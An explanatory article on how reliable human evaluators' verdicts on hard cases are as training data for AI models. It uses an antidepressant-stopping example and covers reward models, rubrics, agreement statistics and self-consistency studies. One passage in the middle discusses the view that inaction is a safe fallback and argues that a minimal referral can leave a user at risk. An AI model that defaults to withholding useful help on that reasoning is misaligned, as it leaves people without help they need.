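# How reliable human judgments about hard cases are as training data for AI

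## What human judgments are used for in training, and what makes a case hard

AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to continue text from books and the internet. This gives them fluency and a great deal of information, but no settled way of treating users. Developers add that afterwards, and much of what they add comes from human judgment. People called evaluators (also annotators, labellers or raters) read a model's answers and record which one is better, or whether an answer is acceptable. Their verdicts feed into the training signal, the feedback used to make a model produce some outputs more often and others less.

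Some tasks don't need human judgments, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known one, or run code against tests, and developers can train on the result directly. No such check exists for advice to a worried person. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, started from the premise that human values are too complex to write down as simple rules. They proposed asking people about many particular cases and training a model on the answers. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, adds a practical reason for using human judgments: telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

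Training on evaluators' verdicts assumes that the verdicts are worth learning from, and on clear cases they mostly are. A hard case is one on which competent, careful evaluators disagree or are unsure. Disagreement is common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that evaluators disagreed on 39% of the pairs of answers in one dataset and 24% in another, mostly for reasons other than carelessness. Many of these disagreements were about length or layout, where little is at stake, but others were about whether the model should have refused the request.

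### An example: stopping an antidepressant

Suppose a user writes that they have felt low for months and asks whether to stop taking their antidepressant without telling their doctor. The evaluator has to choose between two answers. Answer A offers little beyond "speak to your prescriber". Answer B explains the risks of stopping suddenly and then urges the user to contact the prescriber.

Both answers fit the medical advice, which is not in much doubt. In *Stopping antidepressants*, a British leaflet for patients, the Royal College of Psychiatrists advises against stopping suddenly in most cases, because that can cause withdrawal symptoms and raise the chance of becoming unwell again. Most people can come off gradually over weeks or months, and the College advises them to plan this with their prescriber.

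An evaluator who prefers A may reason that the model does not know which drug the user takes and cannot follow up, and that its answer should not make it easier for the user to avoid their doctor. An evaluator who prefers B may reason that the user has already said they do not want to tell their doctor, so a bare referral gives them nothing new, and that they may stop taking the drug abruptly tonight. Clinicians also disagree about similar material. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 71–77% agreement among experts who scored answers on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance.

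### From a preference to a reward model

The evaluator sees the conversation, the two answers and a scale. An early interface at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so evaluators couldn't declare a tie. If the evaluator marks B as slightly better, that mark is stored with the conversation and both answers as one item of preference data. Lambert explains that developers commonly reduce the mark to a binary before training, with B chosen and A rejected. This removes any record of how strongly the evaluator preferred B. When several people have judged the same pair, developers often keep only the majority choice.

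Developers use thousands of these records to train a second model, called a reward model, to give chosen answers higher numerical scores than rejected ones. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them without an evaluator, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Whatever the reward model learned from the antidepressant pair also affects its scores for answers to questions no evaluator saw, such as those about insulin or blood pressure tablets.

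"Chosen" means only that an answer was judged better than the alternative shown with it, so B could misstate the risks and still beat A. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored the two answers about as far apart when evaluators had disagreed as when they had agreed, even when the models were trained on every individual vote. A three-to-two verdict on the antidepressant question may therefore affect the language model's training much as a unanimous one would.

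Outsiders know little about how companies do this. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it, and the mix of human and AI-generated preferences used to train the latest models was unknown.

### From a judgment to a rubric

Developers can also put the judgment into a specification, a written statement of how a model should behave. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes its use of short examples. These often show a difficult request near a decision boundary, usually with one reply that complies with the specification and one that does not. The antidepressant pair could become such an example if the people in charge could agree that B complied. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour in mental health conversations, which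 it uses to teach the model and track its performance. Clinicians helped by writing ideal responses and rating the model's outputs.

A rubric is narrower and often covers a single request. It is a list of criteria, usually with weights. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned rubrics into a training signal. In one version of their method, a language model checks whether an answer meets each criterion, yes or no. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. They weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall at 0.9.

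Suppose a team decides that an answer to the antidepressant question should urge contact with the prescriber (essential), warn against stopping suddenly (essential), mention that people usually come off gradually (important), and avoid proposing doses without knowing the drug (pitfall). Answer A urges contact and proposes no doses, so it scores 1.9 out of 3.6, or 0.53. Answer B does the same and also warns against stopping suddenly, so it scores 2.9, or 0.81. A team that preferred A would have written different criteria, and the grader would have applied those instead.

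Human judgment therefore still matters on this route, but it enters earlier, through the criteria and weights. Gunjal and colleagues measured part of its contribution on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A model trained on a grader's plain 1–10 ratings scored 23.9%. Training with rubrics that a language model wrote unaided raised the score to 32.0%. The score was 35.9% when the language model could consult a reference answer, which stood in for expert judgment, and 34.8% when humans wrote the rubrics. Most of the gain therefore came from breaking the judgment into criteria, and less came from the expert material, though a test that itself grades by rubric is bound to favour models trained on rubrics.

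Human verdicts also help to check the grader. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe how OpenAI tests its models against the Model Spec. People labelled sample replies as compliant or noncompliant, and the team compared those labels with the grader's rubric-based verdicts. Where the two differed, reviewers considered whether the rubric, the grader's reading of it or the human label was wrong. One test prompt needs only a one-sentence rubric: a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. The antidepressant question would need a much longer rubric, and the grader would repeat any mistake in it every time it scored an answer.

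### Four sources of hardness

The antidepressant question is hard in four ways at once, and what helps with one may do nothing for another.

A right answer may exist but be difficult to find. B describes a risk, and an evaluator checking B needs to know how large that risk is. A review by Henssler and colleagues estimated that 31% of people coming off an antidepressant have some withdrawal symptom, or about 15% after subtracting the symptoms that people report on stopping a placebo. In *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal*, Moncrieff, Hobday and colleagues (2025) reanalysed only the five studies in that review with a systematic and relevant measure of symptoms, and estimated 55%, with a confidence interval from 31% to 81% and no subtraction for placebo. Specialists still disagree about this matter of fact. Evaluators need expertise, sources and time for a case like this, and ten more people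 without them would add little.

A case can be hard because information is missing. The Royal College of Psychiatrists lists the drug, the dose, the length of treatment and any past withdrawal symptoms among the things that shape a plan for coming off medication. The user has mentioned none of them. An evaluator who pictures someone three weeks into a low dose will read the two answers differently from one who pictures someone who has spent ten years on paroxetine, a drug with a high risk of withdrawal symptoms. In a similar example from *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), whether a post with a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it. If evaluators are given the missing details but the model in use will not have them, the evaluators are judging a different case. It may be better to offer them a third answer that asks the user for the details.

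Extra context can also increase disagreement. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had people rate the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments. In the most ambiguous tenth of items, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. Adding context to every item raised disagreement between people by 2.06% and 3.54%, respectively. These increases are small, but they are a reason to supply context only where its absence is the problem.

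The instruction may be vague. "Which answer is better?" doesn't specify whether better means safer or more useful, and two evaluators who read it differently might agree at once if someone told them which to judge. Rewriting the instruction is the easiest fix. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes vague instructions from missing information because vagueness calls for work on the instructions, while missing information calls for work on the data. It also cites research on managers who treated widespread disagreement as evaluator error, rejected the work and withheld pay, which does not make an unclear task clearer.

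Evaluators may also disagree because they hold different values. Even when two evaluators have all the facts, the user's full history and a precise instruction, one may believe that adults are entitled to plain information about their own medicine, whatever they mean to do with it, while the other believes that an assistant should never make it easier to bypass a doctor. Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions for these disagreements too, but that would make the judgments agree only because whoever wrote the instructions had already chosen between the two values. OpenAI accepts that models often work where no single morally correct answer could command everyone's agreement. In such cases, a collection needs a decision about whose values count and a record that people disagreed. Discussion reduces some disagreements. In Chen and Zhang's experiment, guidelines that came out of group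 deliberation cut disagreement on the most contested tenth of items by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for toxicity. The reduction was smaller for toxicity, the more value-laden task, but two tasks are too few to establish a general rule.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently judgments repeat. An evaluator who prefers answer B one month and answer A the next, with nothing changed, has given an unreliable judgment. Validity is how well judgments measure what they are meant to measure. If five evaluators are asked which answer is safer, all five might pick B, and pick it again a month later, because it is longer and looks more careful. Their judgments would be reliable, but they would measure length rather than safety, and a reward model trained on them would learn to favour long answers.

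*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) used automated judges instead of human evaluators to assess whether AI models hold back when a medical question lacks necessary details. Pooling judges from several providers made the verdicts more reliable. But when tied votes counted as appropriate answers, the panel matched the stricter clinician no better than the worst single judge did. Requiring unanimity roughly halved the cases in which the judges were too lenient.

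Validity is harder to define when there is no answer key. Irving and Askell suggest that the correct answer is the one a person would give if they had their biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium, and nobody can observe it. Irving and Askell also quote the economist Robert Sugden's objection that a human being is not a rational entity inside an error-prone shell. If he is right, there may be no unbiased answer to recover. They also expect some disagreements to remain however long people reflect. When people disagree about values, then, a judgment can be valid only as a measure of what a particular person or group holds.

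### What Irving and Askell asked

Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to find out by experiment how far human judges can be trusted. They framed their questions around debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, but thought most of them applied to any method that learns from people. Five bear directly on hard cases:

- How good are people as judges by default? If an untrained person falls for a fallacious argument, training on that person's verdicts may teach a model to use such arguments.
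- Can anyone tell good judges from bad? One could compare a person's verdicts with those of other judges, of experts, or of people with more time to think. Testing whether such a filter works still takes questions with known answers.
- Does skill carry across fields? If it does not, a good record on medical questions says little about legal ones.
- Does training help? They list practice, peer review and formal exercises in analysing arguments.
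- Which questions do people answer better? OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), a companion post, notes that judgments of how wrong an action is can shift with the presence of the word "morally" in the question.

They were optimistic because of results in forecasting, where some amateurs stayed accurate for years and brief training in probability still improved forecasts a year or two later. The comparison is limited because events eventually show whether a forecaster was right, but nothing comparable shows whether a person was right to choose B over A.

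Irving and Askell thought that an aligned system, one that reliably does what people want, does not need an answer to everything. It should recognise when a question depends on a disagreement between people, and then either do something reasonable on every side's view or leave the matter to further human deliberation. They believed that inaction is usually a safe fallback in the long run. The antidepressant question shows that it is not always safe. Answer A comes closest to inaction, and it could leave the user to stop the drug that night without a warning. A reply that both sides could accept might warn briefly against stopping suddenly, ask which drug the user takes and why they would rather not tell the doctor, and still urge them to contact the doctor.

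In 2019, Irving and Askell proposed debate experiments with people in the AI roles because AI systems could not yet hold a real debate in ordinary language. They now can. As Irving and Askell expected, AI systems also take on more consequential work and can give plausible but wrong answers whose errors an evaluator will not easily notice. Both developments have made hard cases more pressing. Irving and Askell warned that a system trained on human verdicts might have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best. OpenAI similarly says that ambiguity in written rules has worse consequences as models become more capable and act more on their own. An evaluator can check a paragraph of advice in a few minutes, but may be able to judge only which of two long programs or contract analyses looks right, so a task that was once a clear case becomes a hard one.

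## Measuring whether evaluators agree with each other and with themselves

A team that has collected verdicts on cases like the antidepressant question can check how reliable those verdicts are without knowing the right answers. It can compare different evaluators' verdicts on the same cases, and it can show some cases to the same evaluators twice. Both checks use simple arithmetic, but it is easy to read too much into the results.

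### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement is the share of cases on which two evaluators give the same verdict. Suppose two evaluators judge whether each of 100 answers is acceptable. Both accept 45 answers and both reject 25. Only the first evaluator accepts another 15, and only the second accepts the remaining 15. They agree on 70 answers, so percent agreement is 70%.

Luck alone would produce some of that. Each evaluator accepts 60 answers in total. If both had handed out their 60 acceptances and 40 rejections at random, they would both accept 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the answers and both reject 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, which makes 52% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the evaluators cover:

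κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

A second set of 100 answers, nearly all of them acceptable, gives a very different picture:

| | First set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 45 | 85 |
| Both reject | 25 | 1 |
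| Only the first evaluator accepts | 15 | 7 |
| Only the second evaluator accepts | 15 | 7 |
| Percent agreement | 70% | 86% |
| Chance agreement | 52% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.375 | 0.05 |

Percent agreement has gone up to 86%, but two people who each accepted 92 of the 100 answers at random would reach about 85%. The agreement comes almost entirely from answers that both evaluators accepted. Of the 15 answers that at least one evaluator rejected, both rejected only one. Safety data can easily look like this because most outputs are fine, and the developer mainly needs to learn from the few that are not.

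A low kappa doesn't prove that the evaluators are poor, either. Two evaluators who are each right 85% of the time, independently of one another, will agree on 74.5% of answers on average, whether half or 95% of the answers are acceptable. But their kappa will be 0.49 in the first case and 0.15 in the second. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) discusses how lopsided labels and missing data affect agreement estimates. Kappas from datasets with different mixes of cases are not comparable, so anyone reporting a kappa should also publish the four counts.

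Cohen's kappa fits two evaluators who sort the same cases into categories. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend a relative of it, Fleiss' kappa, when a larger group all see every case. When different people see different cases, they recommend Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between verdicts on the same case. Expected disagreement is the average difference between verdicts drawn at random from the whole collection. For accept-or-reject verdicts, the difference is 0 if two verdicts match and 1 if they don't. For ratings, researchers often square the difference, so the difference between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as the difference between 4 and 5. Alpha for the first set above is 0.378, almost the same as kappa.

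*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives a sense of normal agreement levels from 14 replicated studies in which people labelled texts. Alpha averaged 0.61 in the seven more reliable studies and 0.28 in the other seven.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

If every case has a right answer, agreement says something about accuracy. Suppose that two evaluators are each right with probability p, that their errors are independent, and that they err equally often whichever verdict is right. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

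agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives:

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 73% then implies that each evaluator is right about 84% of the time. OpenAI's experts on mental health conversations agreed 71–77% of the time, so on these assumptions each of them would be right in roughly five cases out of six. (The equation has a second solution, 16%, for evaluators who are usually wrong. The agreement figure alone cannot rule it out.)

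The assumptions fail when some cases are harder than others. If 46% of cases are so clear that both evaluators always get them right, and both guess on the other 54%, they will agree on all of the clear cases and half of the rest, which again makes 73%. Their accuracy is also 73% overall, but only 50% on the hard cases. When difficulty varies, 84% is the highest accuracy that two equally skilled evaluators with 73% agreement could have.

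Shared mistakes are a bigger problem. If a common misconception leads both evaluators to the same wrong verdict on a fifth of the cases, they can agree 73% of the time while each is right 63% of the time. And if evaluators disagree because they hold different values, there may be no right answer, which would leave p undefined.

Researchers can also raise agreement at the expense of validity. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who sorted television shows by how violent they were. The researchers focused on getting high agreement and achieved it, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

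### Ratings, and how many evaluators to average

When evaluators give numbers, such as a harm rating from 0 to 100, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Its basic version describes a single evaluator's ratings:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between evaluators + remaining variance)

An ICC of 0.2 means that a fifth of the variation in individual ratings comes from differences between the answers. The rest comes from who did the rating and from everything else. Averaging the ratings of k evaluators leaves the variance between items alone and divides the other two terms by k, which leads to the Spearman–Brown formula:

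reliability of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

With a single-evaluator ICC of 0.2, three evaluators give a reliability of 0.43, ten give 0.71 and sixteen give 0.80. Reaching 0.90 takes thirty-six.

A published ICC may describe the reliability of one evaluator or of a group's average, and readers need to know which. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports 0.996 for the average of nine people who judged AI answers. That corresponds to about 0.965 for one person, so those evaluators did agree closely. But a team with a single-evaluator ICC of 0.2 could truthfully report 0.80 by averaging sixteen evaluators.

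The formula assumes that additional evaluators come from the same pool as the first ones and that their errors are unrelated. A shared preference for longer answers raises the ICC, and averaging doesn't remove that preference. If evaluators fall into two camps with different values, the average becomes very stable, but it settles between the camps on a score that perhaps no evaluator agrees with.

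The ICC also depends on how much the items differ. Borderline answers vary less than answers that range from harmless to appalling, so the same evaluators will get a lower ICC on them. A team that deliberately collects hard cases can expect a low ICC even from good evaluators.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

An ICC doesn't distinguish between the reasons two evaluators' ratings can differ. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, separates three types of variation. Level noise is the difference in evaluators' overall severity, as when one evaluator's harm ratings average 70 and another's average 50 for the same answers. Pattern noise is the difference in how evaluators judge particular cases. One may be strict about medication and relaxed about insults while a colleague is the reverse, even though their averages match. Occasion noise is variation within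 one person, who may rate the same answer differently when tired.

One round of ratings on the same items is enough to reveal level noise, because the evaluators' averages differ. It isn't enough to distinguish pattern noise from occasion noise. If someone rates answer B twenty points lower than their usual severity would predict, that could reflect a settled view (pattern noise) or a passing mood (occasion noise). A second rating of the same answer helps to separate the two. Half the average squared difference between a person's first and second ratings estimates the variance due to occasion noise. Subtracting the level and occasion variance from the total noise variance leaves the variance due to lasting pattern noise.

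The split between these kinds of noise affects which ratings a team should pay for. Suppose the variance is 100 between items, 80 from level noise, 200 from lasting pattern noise and 120 from occasion noise. The ICC for one evaluator is 100/500, or 0.2. Asking that evaluator four times and averaging the ratings cuts only the occasion noise, to 30, and raises the ICC to 0.24. Averaging one rating from each of four evaluators raises it to 0.5 with the same number of ratings.

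In a case study, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) broke down the variation in labels in a similar way. Much of the disagreement came from stable tendencies of individual evaluators, and ambiguous items did not account for most of it. Some pairs of evaluators also regularly agreed or regularly disagreed with each other.

### Asking the same people again

The most detailed evidence on occasion noise in hard cases comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of its studies, each patient's profile listed the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight category. People answered 60 questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two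 weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the sides and the order of the features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

The results cover the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers. On three easy pairs, where about 99% of all answers favoured the same patient, people stuck to their own usual choice at least 99% of the time. On three controversial pairs, they did so 86–88% of the time. Only five people made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

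These percentages can't fall below 50%, because they count how often each person made their own more frequent choice. On the controversial pairs, they mean a roughly 80% chance that two answers by the same person match. Two answers by different people would match only 50–60% of the time. The most divisive pair split the answers 53 to 47, so one person's choice barely helped predict another's, though it predicted that person's own next choice fairly well. On questions like these, lasting differences between people account for more of the disagreement than occasion noise does.

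On the most divisive pair, answers that went against a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others, so haste does not seem to explain the inconsistency. People were less consistent when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when there were more trade-offs. Some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, but their choices alone cannot show which.

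In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study of the same kind of decision, when participants had to give reasons, some changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count. A changed verdict may therefore be the better one, so it makes sense to ask some evaluators why they changed before treating the difference as noise.

Repeat tests with AI answers are smaller and less encouraging. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers to their own past questions, then judged the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They preferred an answer again 74% of the time if they had first called it "much better", and 59% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". Some of the changes may have been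 small, such as from "slightly better" to "about the same", which was also on the scale. The figures are rough with only ten people, but the researchers still dropped the "slightly better" judgments from their model's data because of this difference.

Evaluators were more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where they rated the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a long delay and in reverse order, their new rating was always within one point of the first, though this is a lenient test on such a short scale. Different evaluators' ratings had a correlation of 0.69 for similarity of form but 0.45 for similarity of meaning.

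*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed research that collects text labels and found that few projects report how far evaluators agree with themselves. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) tested people who labelled hate speech and found that they agreed with themselves less than labelling projects usually assume.

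### Are inconsistent verdicts preferences at all?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that some of the verdicts in training data do not express any preference. They looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people talked to AI models and scored the answers on a scale up to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

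PluriHarms contains no planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find prompts with similar meanings. The model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and identical prompts have a similarity of 1. They set the threshold for counting two prompts as similar at 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, and called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. They also calculated this rate for each evaluator, and the median was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

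Similar prompts may differ in ways that ought to change the score, which is a strong objection in the case of PRISM. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the prompts were identical but the AI's answers were not, and people are entitled to score different answers differently. Only 44 pairs had the same prompt, answer and model.

The 56.4% median is even weaker. In a robustness check at the same threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues count 43,933 PRISM pairs, of which 55% are inconsistent. The median fits that pool much better than it fits the 683 pairs. The larger pool probably consists mostly of different models' answers to the same prompt, because PRISM participants score several models' answers side by side.

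The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of these pairs, the two prompts differed in a way that should affect the rating. For example, one pair asks how to win the trust of children online, who are under 12 in one version and 14 to 16 in the other. The 36% therefore includes people who noticed a real difference.

On the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. But one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and one of the three is doubtful. Both versions are about how to override a nuclear reactor's controls, one "to rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms" and the other to maximise power output while suppressing the automatic shutdown. The first sounds more like sabotage, and its average rating was 15 points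 higher.

The inconsistency is harder to explain away in another pair, where both versions ask how to reverse-engineer an app to find its security flaws. Their average ratings were only one point apart, but 22% of evaluators rated the two versions more than 30 points apart. So the inconsistency is real, though less common than the headline rates suggest. A 15-person survey by the same team also found some sensitivity to wording.

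Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 exact repeats in PRISM into four types of response, each of which calls for different treatment:

- Non-attitudes (25 cases) are scores from people with no real preference. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude such scores or give them less weight.
- Constructed preferences (14 cases) are judgments that people assemble on the spot from whatever stands out. A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from one person, who may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. Here the remedy is a better question.
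- Measurement artifacts (4 cases) come from confusion or inattention, as when someone gave 47 and then 1 to an answer that only repeated the prompt. The team should fix the task or screen the evaluators.
- Genuine preferences (1 case) are real attitudes, which may still be unsettled. One person gave 63 and 85 to an answer that agreed with a political statement. These are fit for training.

The counts depend on interpretation, since nobody can observe why a score changed. The researchers also chose these cases because they were inconsistent, so the counts don't show how common each type is in PRISM as a whole. A repeat test also cannot detect when a person always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting".

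Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the more inconsistent evaluators from PluriHarms flipped the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix supports a smaller number. They repeatedly drew panels of five evaluators and compared the majority verdicts. Using only the more consistent half of the evaluators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure may combine the two counts, which add up to almost 19%.

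Their measure of consistency is also questionable because it does not use repeated items. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much a random selection of that person's ratings varied. But Li and colleagues built the prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful. Someone who rates every self-harm prompt at 90 therefore scores as more consistent than someone who rates a worried parent's question differently from a request for methods.

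This may also help explain why the "consistent" evaluators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. The experiment shows that a five-person verdict can depend on who is on the panel, but not that the excluded people judged worse. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether excluding them would improve a reward model.

### What a dataset should report

Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent on their measure, so a team cannot count on screening out inconsistent evaluators in advance. They recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, in a different session if possible and with at least 20 other items in between. A project that pays $5,000 for 10,000 judgments could add 500 repeats for $250.

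They suggest at least 15–20 repeats per person. These are enough to spot someone who answers almost at random, but too few for fine distinctions, because with 20 repeats a measured self-agreement of 80% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

At a minimum, a dataset of human judgments should come with:

- the number of evaluators per case, and whether the same people judged every case;
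- percent agreement, along with how often evaluators gave each verdict, so that readers can work out the chance level;
- a named coefficient with a confidence interval, such as Krippendorff's alpha or a single-evaluator ICC, plus the reliability of the average if the developer trains on averages;
- the same figures for the hard cases alone, because clear cases can hide near-chance agreement on the rest;
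- self-agreement on repeated cases, with the number of people, the number of repeats and the time between them;
- every individual verdict, with a code in place of the evaluator's name, because nobody can recalculate these figures from majority verdicts alone.

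## Finding the borderline cases and working out why evaluators split on them

A team can compare the agreement rate on its own data with published results, in which two people judging the same pair of AI answers usually agree 60–80% of the time. If they chose at random, they would agree 50% of the time.

### Published agreement rates

One common reference point is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF project in which OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Its paid evaluators agreed with each other on 72% of the pairs of summaries in the training data. On a subset that the researchers also judged, evaluators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The last two figures are too uncertain to show which rate is higher, but even the researchers, who designed the task, disagreed with each other on about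 a quarter of the pairs.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The evaluators who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, who had not taken the project's screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a lower figure, about 63%, but this measures agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers, not among the crowdworkers themselves.

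These averages cover easy and hard pairs together. OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 80% of the easiest pairs, which compared a model's summary with one written by a person, and on about 65% of the hardest, where both summaries came from the same trained model. Passing a test on clear cases is weak evidence that evaluators will agree on other cases. In *HREF* (2024), evaluators had to get at least nine of ten clear-cut pairs right to take part, but their agreement with the rest of the group on ordinary pairs averaged only 67%, and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task.

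Reported agreement is much higher for more recent datasets. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset from the chip company Nvidia in which evaluators rated answers on a five-point scale. Agreement on helpfulness, measured with a weighted kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.465 at first. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified how the guidelines applied to unusual cases, removed evaluators who often disagreed with others and kept only the three ratings closest to each other. It reached 0.791 after they also dropped about a tenth of the samples, where ratings still differed widely. Altogether they excluded about half of all ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used similar filters on a dataset of over 40,000 pairs and reported 0.890.

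Clearer guidelines probably account for some of the improvement, but the filters raise agreement on their own. Suppose five people toss coins to choose between A and B. At least three will always match, so a team that keeps the three most similar verdicts will record perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on a longer scale, and most HelpSteer2 answers had only three ratings. But the team sent an answer to two more people only when the first three ratings differed by more than two points, so the selection was strongest on the cases that evaluators found hardest.

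Zhang and colleagues put the excluded HelpSteer2 samples back and calculated a weighted kappa of 0.389. They inferred preferences from the difference between two ratings, so their figure isn't directly comparable with 0.791. For MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs in which four people judged each pair, they found 0.268. A team looking for hard cases should ask for the unfiltered judgments, because the filters remove many of those cases.

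Many projects don't publish an agreement figure. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checked 284 conference papers in which people evaluated long AI-written texts. Only 46% of them reported agreement, and the share was 51% among papers that mentioned more than one evaluator. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers often left out agreement values, especially when they used people to evaluate a model. Typical agreement may be lower than the published figures suggest if authors are more likely to report good agreement than poor agreement.

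### How physicians graded HealthBench

None of these rates shows why people disagreed. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, allows a closer look at health. It contains 5,000 conversations, many of them generated by AI models. *Dissecting HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries developed its criteria. The benchmark has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation according to *ClinConsensus* (2026).

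Each criterion describes one thing an answer might do and carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for faults. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) lists factual accuracy, appropriate escalation and following instructions among the things criteria cover. OpenAI normally uses its model GPT-4.1 as the grader, which marks each criterion as met or not met.

To check GPT-4.1's grading, OpenAI also collected yes-or-no verdicts from physicians on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Each case in this part of HealthBench is one answer judged on one criterion, and 94% of the cases have verdicts from exactly two physicians. OpenAI reported agreement of 55–75%, both between physicians and between physicians and GPT-4.1.

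OpenAI's 55–75% range for agreement between physicians is lower than the raw verdicts suggest. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases and agreed on 77.5%. OpenAI's range may refer to macro F1, a score that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight even though "not met" is much rarer. Borgohain and Mariathas report a macro F1 between physicians of 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme. If two physicians each mark 77% of cases as met, as these physicians did overall, and disagree on 22.5%, their macro F1 is about 0.68 and their kappa about 0.37. If OpenAI's range is macro F1, comparing it with InstructGPT's 73% doesn't show that physicians agree less than ordinary evaluators.

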